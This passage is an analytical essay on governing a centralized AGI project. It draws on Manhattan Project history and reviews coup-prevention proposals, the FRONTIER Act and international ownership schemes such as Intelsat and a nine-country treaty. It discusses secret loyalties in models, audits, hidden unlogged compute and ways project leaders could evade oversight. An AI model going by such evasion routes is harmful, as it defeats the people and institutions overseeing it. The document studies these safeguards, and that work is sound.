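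The scientists lobbied Congress and formed organizations, including what became the Federation of American Scientists. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes their campaign for civilian control of research and some form of international control. TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that some even talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Inside the government, Senator Arthur Vandenberg helped them by using a procedural maneuver to delay the bill, Truman withdrew his support for it, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement in December.

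The campaign worked partly because the government now needed Congress to pass a law. In June 1945, a few officials could reject the Franck Report in private, but the May-Johnson bill needed votes from hundreds of legislators who were hearing from angry physicists.

That influence did not protect individual scientists for long. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, chaired the new Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisory committee when it advised in 1949 against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the programme anyway. In June 1954, after a security hearing, the commissioners voted four to one to revoke Oppenheimer's clearance, a day before it would have expired. The majority cited his character and his Communist associations, but his defenders believed he was being punished for his advice. Henry Smyth, who had written the official report on the bomb,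 dissented. The Department of Energy vacated the decision in 2022 because it considered the process unfair.

Many scientists had campaigned for civilian control as a protection against the Army, but it was a civilian commission that took away Oppenheimer's clearance.

### The settlement of 1946

Truman signed McMahon's bill, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, on 1 August. It created an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time civilians, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. The act also gave the government control over the production, ownership and use of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb.

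| Question | During the war | From January 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the programme? | Groves, under the Military Policy Committee | Five civilian commissioners |
| Who owned the fissile material? | The government, through the Army | The government, through the Commission |
| Who held finished bombs? | The Army | The Commission, under Truman |
| Who operated the main plants? | Private contractors | Private contractors |
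| What did Congress know? | A few leaders knew the purpose | The Commission had to keep a joint committee informed |

The joint committee had nine senators and nine representatives. In its first report, the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) acknowledged its duty to keep them fully and currently informed. In 1945, by contrast, a member of the relevant House subcommittee had to threaten an investigation to find out how much the Army had spent on roads. The commissioners did not have to follow their scientific advisers, however, according to the encyclopedia article *Atomic Energy Acts*.

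Physical custody of the bombs was a further check. Truman's administration feared that the military might use them prematurely, so the Commission kept almost all of them. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military held nearly every weapon but still needed the President's authority, direct or delegated, to use one (The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). The Commission's custody was therefore a check for only a few years, although the act's wording on custody hardly changed.

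The act also restricted information about making atomic weapons even when a private researcher had discovered it. Ordinary classification rules give officials no such power over a private AI lab's research. Some scientists had warned that nationalizing atomic research would be a fatal error, but the act kept the state's monopoly while replacing the soldiers in charge with civilians.

Contractors employed most of the workforce. During the war, DuPont ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington; Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge; and the University of California ran Los Alamos. The Commission continued this arrangement, known as "government-owned, contractor-operated". The government owns the site, the equipment and the product, while a company or university hires the staff and manages the work. A contractor can therefore refuse to continue, but it cannot take the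 product with it. DuPont, which had been reluctant to take part, left Hanford in 1946, and the plant kept running under General Electric.

The Commission later had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics thought it favored the industry, much as Alfred Kahn thought airline regulators favored the airlines. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974 and the joint committee three years later.

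### How well the comparison fits AI

The government was the bomb project's only source of money and its only customer. The project's wartime cost was about $30 billion to $50 billion in today's dollars, according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. That is roughly what a 5 percent stake in OpenAI was worth in March 2026. In 1946, Congress could make fissile material public property without much trouble because the government already owned nearly all of it. To own AI in the same way, the government would have to buy or seize model weights and data centers from companies whose shareholders expect large profits.

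Private money could also make the project harder for Congress to check. Roosevelt's officials approached congressional leaders in 1944 because they needed more money than they could quietly divert. If the companies paid for a joint AGI project themselves, they might never need money from Congress, and a member like Engel would then have no spending bill to hold up. Investors would question the spending, but mostly because they wanted a return.

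The government could not hide the whole AI industry as Groves hid the bomb, because OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models to the public, and outsiders can test them. The labs could still keep their newest models secret.

The labs' products also give them a stronger position than the wartime contractors had. DuPont could quit Hanford, but it could not withhold the plutonium, because the government owned it. A lab that owns its model weights can withhold them. It would lose that advantage if it agreed to operate a government-owned project. Officials could then replace it, as they replaced DuPont, if enough of its researchers stayed on the project.

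Government ownership of fissile material worked as a control because anyone who wanted more plutonium needed a reactor and a chemical plant. A model's weights can be copied in hours, so a commission that legally owned a model would control it only if no department or company had kept a copy. Compute is a closer equivalent to fissile material because it is expensive and bulky and comes from few suppliers. But private companies already own most of it and use it for many ordinary purposes.

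The project's reliance on a foreign threat applies more directly to an AGI project. Fear of a German bomb drove the early work, but German researchers made little progress during the war. The Allies confirmed this only after a mission to Europe in 1944. The project didn't slow down, because the United States was also fighting Japan and the plants were nearly ready. If an AGI project found that China was far behind, its leaders might likewise have other reasons to continue.

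The most reassuring part of the history is that Groves gave up control peacefully. He opposed McMahon's bill, lost, and handed over the plants and bombs when the Commission took charge on 1 January 1947. But he depended on Congress, soldiers and contractors, whose cooperation the leaders of an AGI project might not need. Those leaders might also be able to entrench themselves much further than Groves could in the 17 months between Hiroshima and the handover. The Army could build a few more bombs in that time, but an AGI that automated its own development might become far more capable before Congress finished debating a bill.

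## Rules proposed for a government-led project

Several writers and legislators have proposed rules to bind the leaders of an AGI project while those leaders still depend on other people, as Groves did. Many of these rules would stop a rogue official or a reckless executive, but far fewer would work if the President and the lab's chief executive agreed to break them, because those two command or employ most of the people who would enforce the rules.

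### Rules against a seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends that AI projects write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders. It recommends that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Forethought's summary of the paper names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, but these same people would be in charge of most of the recommended measures.

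Staff can cite a written rule on legitimate use when they object to an order. If the project's documents forbid using a model to spy on legislators, an engineer ordered to do so knows that the order breaks the rules, whereas people could dispute whether a general ban on "misuse" applies. The lab would normally write the rules for its models and the government would write those for its officials, so together they could rewrite both. Requiring them to publish every change would help, because Congress and the press would notice if they removed a prohibition. However, the project's leaders could still order a secret exception without changing the published rules.

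If the models are trained to refuse illegal orders, stopping such an order no longer depends on an engineer's courage. The models have to refuse illegal orders from everyone, including the President, the chief executive and the researchers who train the next model. This is fairly simple when the order is to arrest the opposition, but much harder when a President invokes emergency powers and government lawyers have written a memo calling the order lawful, because a model that overruled them would be acting as a constitutional court. A workable rule might list a few acts that the model refuses whatever the legal argument, and have it wait for a judge's decision in doubtful cases.

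The leaders could get around the model's refusals by retraining it or by using a version without refusals, which labs often keep for testing dangerous capabilities. A project could guard against this by requiring two people from different institutions to unlock the weights. This requirement adds little protection if both institutions answer to the leaders who want to break the rule.

An audit for secret loyalties has a similar problem with copies. Besides access to the weights and the training data, auditors need a way to confirm that the army is using the same model they examined. They could compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in the weights changes, and compare it with the hash of the model in use. They would have to repeat the audit after every retraining. The leaders could choose friendly auditors or withhold some of the training data. They would find it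 harder to handpick auditors who worked for Congress, although the executive branch could obstruct those auditors by denying them security clearances.

Shared access is meant to prevent a small group from having much better advice than everyone else. If the leaders of both parties in Congress, the courts and some outside researchers could use the President's model, they could ask it how a President might misuse it and how to respond. The easiest way to cheat would be to give them a weaker model, or the same model with much less compute. They could detect this by giving both versions the same hard problems, but only if someone let them test the President's version. Wider access also makes it more likely that someone will steal the model or misuse it to make weapons, so these users would probably get a version that refuses more requests, which would put them at a disadvantage in a political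 struggle.

Logs can expose an abuse that the other rules fail to prevent. To catch an abuse by both leaderships, the project would have to send copies of the logs automatically to an overseer whom neither leadership controls, so that nobody could destroy the evidence by deleting the originals. The leaders might then run an unlogged copy of the AI elsewhere, so the overseer could also look for compute that the logs do not explain. For example, if a data center's power use suggests that 100,000 chips are running and the logs account for only 80,000, the overseer should ask what the other 20,000 are being used for.

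Buying from several providers limits the damage that one compromised provider can do. If three independent companies each supplied a third of the army's AI systems, a secret loyalty in one company's systems would not affect the other two thirds. Even a third might be enough for a coup, since some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. A government that has merged all its labs has only one provider to buy from, so this safeguard is hard to combine with a centralized project.

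### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers the case where the US government has put all AGI development into one project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether it should. Her paper announces four priorities for the project but sets out only three:

- It should keep assessing how hard it is to align very capable AI. If methods for reducing deception keep working as models grow, for example, that is evidence that alignment is relatively easy.
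- It should keep the option of abandoning the race if building AGI safely looks infeasible.
- It should plan from the start for what happens after AGI, including how the United States could use a decisive advantage without violence and without provoking retaliation. She warns that this may prove impossible.

She then proposes seven safety features, which she says draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance (the main questions are prepared, but the interviewer can follow up on the answers). The main text doesn't give the number of interviews, the questions, or how she turned the answers into recommendations. Readers therefore can't tell which features many of the experts supported, and have to judge each one on its merits.

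| Feature | Who would operate it | How the President and the project's head could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting, dissent and whistleblower protection | Technical staff report to leaders, auditors and risk monitors | Ignore the reports, or classify the complaints |
| Emergency pauses | Technical staff can start one, and the Board decides whether to resume | Use a model that has already finished training |
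| Oversight by a Board | Experts whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms | Choose loyal members, or dismiss the others |
| Audit and risk monitoring | An internal audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, and a separate risk team | Dismiss the inspector general, or withhold records |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | A government office outside the development teams | Order the office to do nothing |
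| Verification research | A national laboratory | Refuse to join an agreement that would use the technology |
| A plan for automated research | Safety teams, with the Board's approval | Change the limits with the consent of a loyal Board |

Most of these features are designed to prevent accidents, and several look quite good at it. Technical teams would have to report dangerous capabilities regularly, such as every quarter, and whenever effective compute grew by a set factor or a model showed a listed capability. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a channel for critical intelligence that the US government set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

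Under the proposal, a researcher who disagreed with the leadership could take the dispute to a three-person panel, as at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors. The researcher could stay anonymous by having a surrogate speak for them. The proposal would also change whistleblower law, which currently protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger". That is hard to prove for an unprecedented catastrophe, so the law would instead protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

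Even a junior researcher could pause a training run. The request would go to a designated senior employee who had been kept away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The researcher might then have an hour to write a justification, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. She compares this with Toyota's factories, where any production worker can stop the line. A saboteur could abuse the rule, but she thinks the one-hour limit reduces that risk.

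A supermajority of the Board would also have to approve a safety case from the technical team at each of these points: before pre-training, after pre-training, before using a model internally, and before giving it access to more systems, data or compute. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's. She concludes that pauses are likely and that following her rules would delay AGI. These delays make the rules more useful against accidents, but also give impatient leaders a strong reason to evade them.

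The Board would do much less to prevent an abuse of power. It would decide whether a model was technically safe to train and use, but she wants its authority to stop there "as far as possible", so that the Board does not become too powerful. So the Board could correctly approve a well-aligned model, and the President could then use it to track his opponents. She recognizes the danger of concentrated power but treats it as beyond the scope of her paper.

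Her closest model for choosing the Board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, with no more than three from the same party. A similar party limit would make it harder for a President to fill the Board with supporters, if the Senate took the confirmations seriously. Keeping independent members in office could be harder than appointing them. In June 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before his term ended.

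Inspectors general are similarly vulnerable to dismissal. Congress gave them power to demand documents and investigate complaints inside federal agencies, and it requires the secretary of defense to send their findings to Congress twice a year. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise for the AGI project. In January 2025, however, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who had sued. An auditor dismissed from the AGI project could therefore lose access long before a court ruled the dismissal unlawful.

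The intelligence and planning office, which would also track China's progress, would prepare for a coup attempt by people inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that this might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. That could work against a rogue executive, but it could fail completely if the President was one of the plotters, since he would command the soldiers. Her plan also lets the President halt training on his own authority, but gives nobody else a comparable power to stop him from using a finished model.

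The verification project might constrain the leaders more than its purpose suggests. It would develop ways to check that countries comply with an agreement to limit AI, including controls built into chips. By one estimate, researchers could make a compelling prototype of one flexible kind of control in about 18 months. If the United States joined such an agreement, foreign inspectors would have a reason to look for a secret American training run, and the President could not fire them. But they would have little reason to object to a permitted model that he used only against Americans.

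Her last feature would limit how much AI could speed up the project's research. If automated research made development 30 times faster, she argues, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. A hard limit would keep human review possible and give outsiders more time to learn what the project was doing.

### A project that only does pre-training

Another proposal would narrow the project's work. A single organization would do all the pre-training and test the models for catastrophic risks. It could train them further only as much as its own research and testing required. More than five companies would then adapt the models to particular uses, build products and sell access to the public.

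This would end the domestic race in pre-training while preserving competition among products. The project could not charge monopoly prices or use large commercial income for lobbying, because it would have no products to sell. An army or a ministry could also buy from separate companies, which would restore part of the protection that a merger removes.

It restores only part, because every product would start from the same model. A secret loyalty that survived the companies' own training could appear in all the products. Giving the companies the weights would help them find it, but would also give thieves several more targets. That trade-off is probably unavoidable in this design.

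The ban on other activities would be hard for outsiders to police. The project would still hold the newest model, and adapting it for a political campaign or a hacking operation would take far less compute than pre-training it. The project could also build AI agents to speed up its own research, so its leaders would keep exclusive access to one of the most valuable uses of AGI. Supporters of the idea accept that they have not yet shown how to reliably limit the project's power.

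If the President and the head of the project agreed to break the ban, the companies might notice. They would be testing each new model closely and would lose money if the project withheld its best one. But the government could threaten to cut off a company that complained and supply only its rivals. The companies would be safer if a law guaranteed all of them the same models on the same day and let them sue if the project broke the guarantee.

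### The bills before Congress

As of late 2026, the most detailed rules are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and sets stricter duties for larger developers. The strictest apply to companies that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past three years.

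| Duty | Who carries it out | Who checks the work | When it starts for companies that already qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks | Large developers | An outside auditor, every year | Within one year of enactment |
| Report serious safety incidents, generally within 72 hours | All frontier developers | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | After the Under Secretary sets up a reporting system, due within 180 days |
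| Assess whether the company's plan and practices are adequate, at least every six months | A licensed evaluator that the company hires | The Under Secretary, who can revoke the licence | Within one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first available evaluator |

The evaluators would have to be independent of the AI industry, and companies would have to let them see unredacted records and question staff. They would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which is an improvement on the voluntary White House Accord. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on whether the evaluators were independent enough, but its oversight would be limited to those reports.

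The bill's requirements would take effect slowly for a technology changing this quickly. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 August to write the licensing rules. If the first licence came that day, the largest labs would have until 28 August 2028 to hire an evaluator, and its first report might not arrive until February 2029. AI research could be fully automated by then, if Wiblin is right about 2027. The Under Secretary could also prevent the duty to hire an evaluator from ever starting by never licensing one.

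The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would take effect as soon as the company received it. The Secretary would have to give written reasons and consult the Under Secretary, but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. According to PRIA, a website that summarizes bills, defying an order could bring a $10 million fine and ten years in prison.

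This would be a strong power over a lab that resists the government, but it would do little about a lab that helps the government abuse a model. The bill allows but does not require the Secretary to issue an order, and the President can dismiss a Secretary who tries to issue one. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who licenses the evaluators, so the Senate might not get a vote on that appointment. The President could also pardon anyone convicted of a federal crime for defying an order.

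The definition of catastrophe leaves another gap. It requires a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon, an autonomous attack or crime, or a model that escapes control. Using AI to spy on Congress or manipulate an election would usually not qualify. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. That exclusion would not cover an illegal coup, but the administration's own lawyers would be the first to decide what is lawful. A nationalized project that sold nothing might not count as a developer, because the bill covers entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce".

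State attorneys general are the bill's best protection against an agreement between the two leaderships. Those who ask to take part would receive incident reports and evaluators' findings. They could sue a company that hid information for up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued, and the President could not dismiss them. But a suit by the US Attorney General would prevent states from bringing new cases over the same violations and would pause cases they had already started. A friendly federal suit that ended in a small penalty might therefore protect a lab from a serious state suit.

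Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who worked on the bill with Obernolte, was rewriting it in November and might go ahead without him. Her version would override only less strict state AI laws. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Those changes would give states more room to impose their own duties on a lab protected by the federal government.

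Anthropic's draft bill would have a federal judge decide whether to halt a dangerous model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a court in Washington to halt the model. No other federal agency or officer could suspend a model. This would protect a lab from orders such as the Fable 5 directive, which is part of the bill's appeal to Anthropic. But judges can rule only on cases brought to them, and if Commerce and the lab both wanted to continue, neither would go to court. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

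Two proposals share the name SAFE AI Act. In the House, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). An outline creates no legal duties, so it has no start date to compare with the FRONTIER Act's. Senator Mark Warner's version is part of a framework he published in July. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would prohibit software meant to bypass models' safety controls and have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, lead a process for testing and verifying models. Government testers don't depend on a lab for their pay, but they work for the President.

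Two other proposals rely on different officials, both in the President's cabinet, to act first. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Senate negotiators have discussed letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that a company is taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. Companies could go to court to challenge a decision to block a model.

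Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further and would ban superintelligence. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that their definition includes AI capable of dominating humans "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This addresses the danger of a coup much more directly than the FRONTIER Act, which measures harm in deaths and dollars. Crowell & Moring add that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for lab employees who disable safeguards or deploy unauthorized systems. An engineer could cite such a law when refusing an order, though a promise of a presidential pardon would weaken that argument. A President cannot pardon state crimes, so similar state laws would be harder to evade.

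In late 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for standards in "People must remain in control of the future". Standards can help a lab's staff recognize an abuse. But unless a law lets someone outside the lab enforce the standards, its leaders can drop them, just as they can drop their promises under the White House Accord.

### A joint committee of Congress

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants Congress to create a joint select committee on AI, with members from both chambers. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the think tank presents the committee as the best hope for action on automated AI research, which it considers an urgent danger.

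There is a practical case for such a committee, because AI affects commerce, defense, intelligence and science, which separate committees handle in each chamber. Even the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees. A single committee could question a lab and a government department about the same model and compare their answers, and it could afford a few technical experts of its own. Congress could create it by concurrent resolution, which does not need the President's signature, a major advantage when the President opposes binding rules.

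Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a select panel in November to protect their own jurisdictions. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker in January, had declined to rule one out. In the Senate, Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee. Schumer has not taken a position.

More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to help write bills and to respond rapidly when AI systems fail, using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. The caucus cannot compel testimony, so it depends on those contacts being willing to talk.

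A joint committee with subpoena power could demand logs, contracts and sworn testimony. If both leaderships refused, however, the President could again obstruct it. Congress can hold a witness in contempt, but the Justice Department usually has to prosecute, and it has declined to prosecute officials who withheld documents on a President's instructions. Congress could sue, which takes time, or cut off federal funding, which matters less to a project funded by private investors. The Senate can also hold up nominees, and Wiblin suggests using confirmations to question candidates for jobs that involve AI.

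The committee would be more likely to discover an abuse if the project had to report to it without being asked. The Atomic Energy Act gave its joint committee a right to be kept informed. Congress could create a similar duty for an AGI project and require the company and the government to report separately, so that each report could expose lies in the other. This would require a statute, and therefore either the President's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

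## Proposals for shared ownership, membership and votes

Many of the rules proposed for an AGI project depend on inspectors, officials or engineers whom the President or the lab's chief executive can dismiss. Because neither can dismiss a foreign government or a large shareholder, some writers would change who owns the project or votes in it. One design relies on the stock market, another on a treaty among nine countries, and a third on American allies who would help pay for the project without a vote.

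### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) would leave AGI development to companies but let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. He takes no position on whether one company or several should lead. His most detailed example is a publicly traded American company, AGI Corp. Even governments that the US government regards as rivals could invest in it, up to a limit such as 20 percent of the shares for any one country.

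The US government would regulate AGI Corp. It could block a product, or stop development until the company met safety standards. It might also help the company stay ahead, for example by making it harder for competitors to get chips. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell, and would ideally put those promises into laws and treaties. The company would protect itself further by keeping some data centers and intellectual property abroad, out of the US government's reach.

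Shareholders would not necessarily have votes in proportion to their shares. Bostrom suggests classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, though he says the numbers are only illustrative. The shares with 1,000 votes might go to founders and other "key parties". If AGI Corp had a million shares, of which 1,000 carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the special shares would have 1,000,000 votes and the others 999,000. The owners of 0.1 percent of the shares would then control the company. A country that had bought its full 20 percent in ordinary shares would have about 10 percent of the votes. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but the basic design doesn't guarantee this.

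He prefers this arrangement partly because property law already exists and has survived many disputes, while a new AGI body would be untested. Wide ownership would also give powerful people a personal reason to defend the company against seizure. Rival countries that expected a share of the profits might race a little less hard, although he doesn't think this would make them give up their own projects today.

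Bostrom compares the model with a Manhattan Project, a version of CERN (the European physics laboratory) and a version of Intelsat, an international satellite consortium. A national project would need enormous public funding, exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live outside the United States, and lack the dual veto of company and government. A "CERN for AGI" would be fairer to other countries but slower to set up, and its staff would come from so many countries that theft would be hard to prevent. An "Intelsat for AGI" would seem more dignified to many governments than an American company, and other countries' profits would escape American taxes. But he thinks private co-owners offer better protection from the host state. Multinationals that build in countries with weak courts sometimes bring in prominent local families as investors for the same reason.

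His argument about fairness uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership. For a nationalized American project it would be about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, because everyone else would have nothing. The comparison is fair for money, but it understates how unequal control would be under the corporate model. An American with no savings has a vote in a national project but none in AGI Corp, and shares with 1,000 votes each would make votes much more unequally distributed than shares.

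Critics have objected that the model amounts to letting the companies do as they like. Bostrom accepts that the present situation roughly approximates the model. When he wrote in June 2025, Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded, and large investors from friendly countries could probably negotiate stakes in the private labs. He sees the model partly as a reason not to nationalize the companies, which would move further away from it. He also replies that governments would still regulate the companies or form a partnership with them. This answers the objection, but it means that much of the restraint on the companies comes from regulation, and his paper does not cover the details of that regulation.

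Others object that founders and early investors, who in their view made the world more dangerous, would receive the largest rewards. Bostrom answers that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules. Governments could still tax it, he says, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. Such a tax would reduce a founder's wealth but not his votes, unless he had to sell his special shares to pay it.

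The arrangement could also be hard to change later. Bostrom intends it for the period before full superintelligence, after which he expects people to redesign their institutions, perhaps with very good AI advice. But the promises, treaties and foreign data centers that stop a President from seizing the company would also stop a later Congress from changing who controls it.

### The first project as a world government

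Whether shareholders would make acceptable rulers matters if the company ends up with political power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI, whoever runs it, could become a world government without anyone planning it:

1. Suppose developers can make AGI reliably follow its model specification. Someone must write the specification and settle what it leaves unclear, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board.
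2. If AGI then speeds up its own development enough, it soon leads to superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence might let the project automate nearly the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up.
4. At that point, the project decides what happens next. It could hand power back, but only if it chose to.

The argument depends on its second and third steps, which are both speculative. Progress may slow, competitors may catch up within months, or other countries may force the project to share its models by threatening war or cutting off chips. Forethought says only that the possibility is serious enough to influence the design.

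It concludes from that possibility that a government should lead the project, because company boards aren't designed to control an army. By default, it argues, a company would build an AGI that obeyed either its chief executive or its board, and the chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it. It also concludes that several democratic governments should share control, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

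Countries' votes should be weighted and fixed. If each country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If each person had one vote, a country might gain votes very quickly after AGI by creating digital citizens. Suppose two countries have 100 million people each and one of them adds 900 million digital citizens. It would then have 1 billion of the 1.1 billion votes, or 91 percent. Fixed shares would keep the two countries equal, but each citizen of the larger country would have only a tenth as much influence as a citizen of the smaller one, which Forethought recognizes as a problem.

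A time limit is meant to deal with that and other mistakes. People don't know how to design a world government for the period after AGI, so the members would govern the project under interim rules and agree to renegotiate them.

Forethought defends excluding most of the world by comparing how many people would be represented. Going from one ruler to an electorate of a hundred million multiplies that number by a hundred million, while extending the electorate to everyone alive multiplies it by less than a hundred. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the likely member countries. These arguments support fearing autocracy more than an incomplete democracy. Someone in Nigeria or Brazil would still have little reason to trust the result, so the proposal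 also promises outsiders benefits and respect for their sovereignty.

### Intelsat and its votes

The idea of fixed terms followed by renegotiation comes from Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells its history. In 1961 the Soviet Union led the space race, but the United States had better communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a worldwide system that would win over developing countries, and he didn't want the telephone company AT&T to build a monopoly that served only rich countries.

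Congress created a private company called COMSAT in 1962. Telephone and other communications carriers owned half of it and members of the public owned the other half, and the President appointed three of its 15 directors. In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat to own the satellites, with COMSAT as manager. COMSAT hired other companies to build the satellites.

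Votes depended on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 percent. New members could receive at most 17 percent in total, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room. The American share could never fall below 50.5 percent. (These figures don't quite fit together, because 83 percent of 60.1 is only 49.9. A starting share of 61 percent would fit.)

However, fourteen kinds of important decision needed the United States' votes plus another 12.5 percent, which it could not get without some European support. For some of these, such as budgets, contracts and launches, the additional share needed fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5 percent between them, so if all three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay a launch but not prevent it. In practice, the members made most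 decisions unanimously.

In 1969 the founders began the renegotiation they had promised, and the new terms took effect in February 1973. The terms capped the American share at 40 percent, however much the country used the system, and COMSAT gave up the management by 1979. Intelsat's satellites had reached every continent in 1969, and the Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small. Regional satellites and fiber-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and the members privatized it in 2001.

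So a dominant country can agree to a limited period of control and then actually give some of it up. But the United States needed other countries throughout the satellite project, because a satellite couldn't carry calls to Paris unless France built a ground station or let somebody else build one. The United States may need no such permission to use a finished AGI. Forethought points out that the country depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, chiefly because of chips. That dependence is a reason to include allies from the beginning, but it may end before the renegotiation.

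One reader of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* objected that a multilateral project could hardly keep its technology from spreading. Intelsat members had free access to inventions and technical data. The same access in an AGI project would give spies and thieves more places to steal the technology from.

### Nine founders and their shares

The philosopher William MacAskill has turned these ideas into a draft treaty. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) names nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply things that chipmakers need. Taiwan, despite its chip factories, could join only later, because MacAskill wants to make it easier for China to take part.

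The project would hire one or more labs to build AGI and would own everything they produced. Members would agree not to train models with more than 10<sup>27</sup> calculations unless the project approved. The project would spend perhaps three or ten times as much on training as anyone would otherwise, to build a long enough lead that it could slow down at dangerous moments. Non-member countries that also refrained from large training runs would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would lose all trade in AI.

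The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15 percent. The treaty would reserve 10 percent for countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23 percent in stages. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. A lab hired by the project would therefore be a contractor with no formal control over it, much like DuPont at the wartime plutonium plant.

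Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. These include any decision the draft treaty does not list as major, apparently including who may read the logs and which skills to train. For a major decision, such as a change to the model's basic goals, the proposal's summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes.

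That omission could matter a great deal. Suppose the President wants to remove a rule that prevents the AI from being loyal to any one country, and the project counts only voting shares. The table also assumes that the reserved shares carry votes once the project distributes them, which the proposal leaves unclear.

| Who has votes | American share of the votes | Support the US still needs to reach two-thirds |
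|---|---|---|
| Only the nine founders | 52 ÷ 67 = 77.6% | None |
| Founders and countries with reserved shares, after companies buy the other 23% | 52 ÷ 77 = 67.5% | None |
| The same countries, after governments buy the other 23% | 52% | 14.7 of the remaining 48 points |

Under the draft treaty, the United States could remove the rule by itself unless governments outside the founding group held more than 11 points of voting shares. It could also amend the treaty by itself, since amendments need the same majority.

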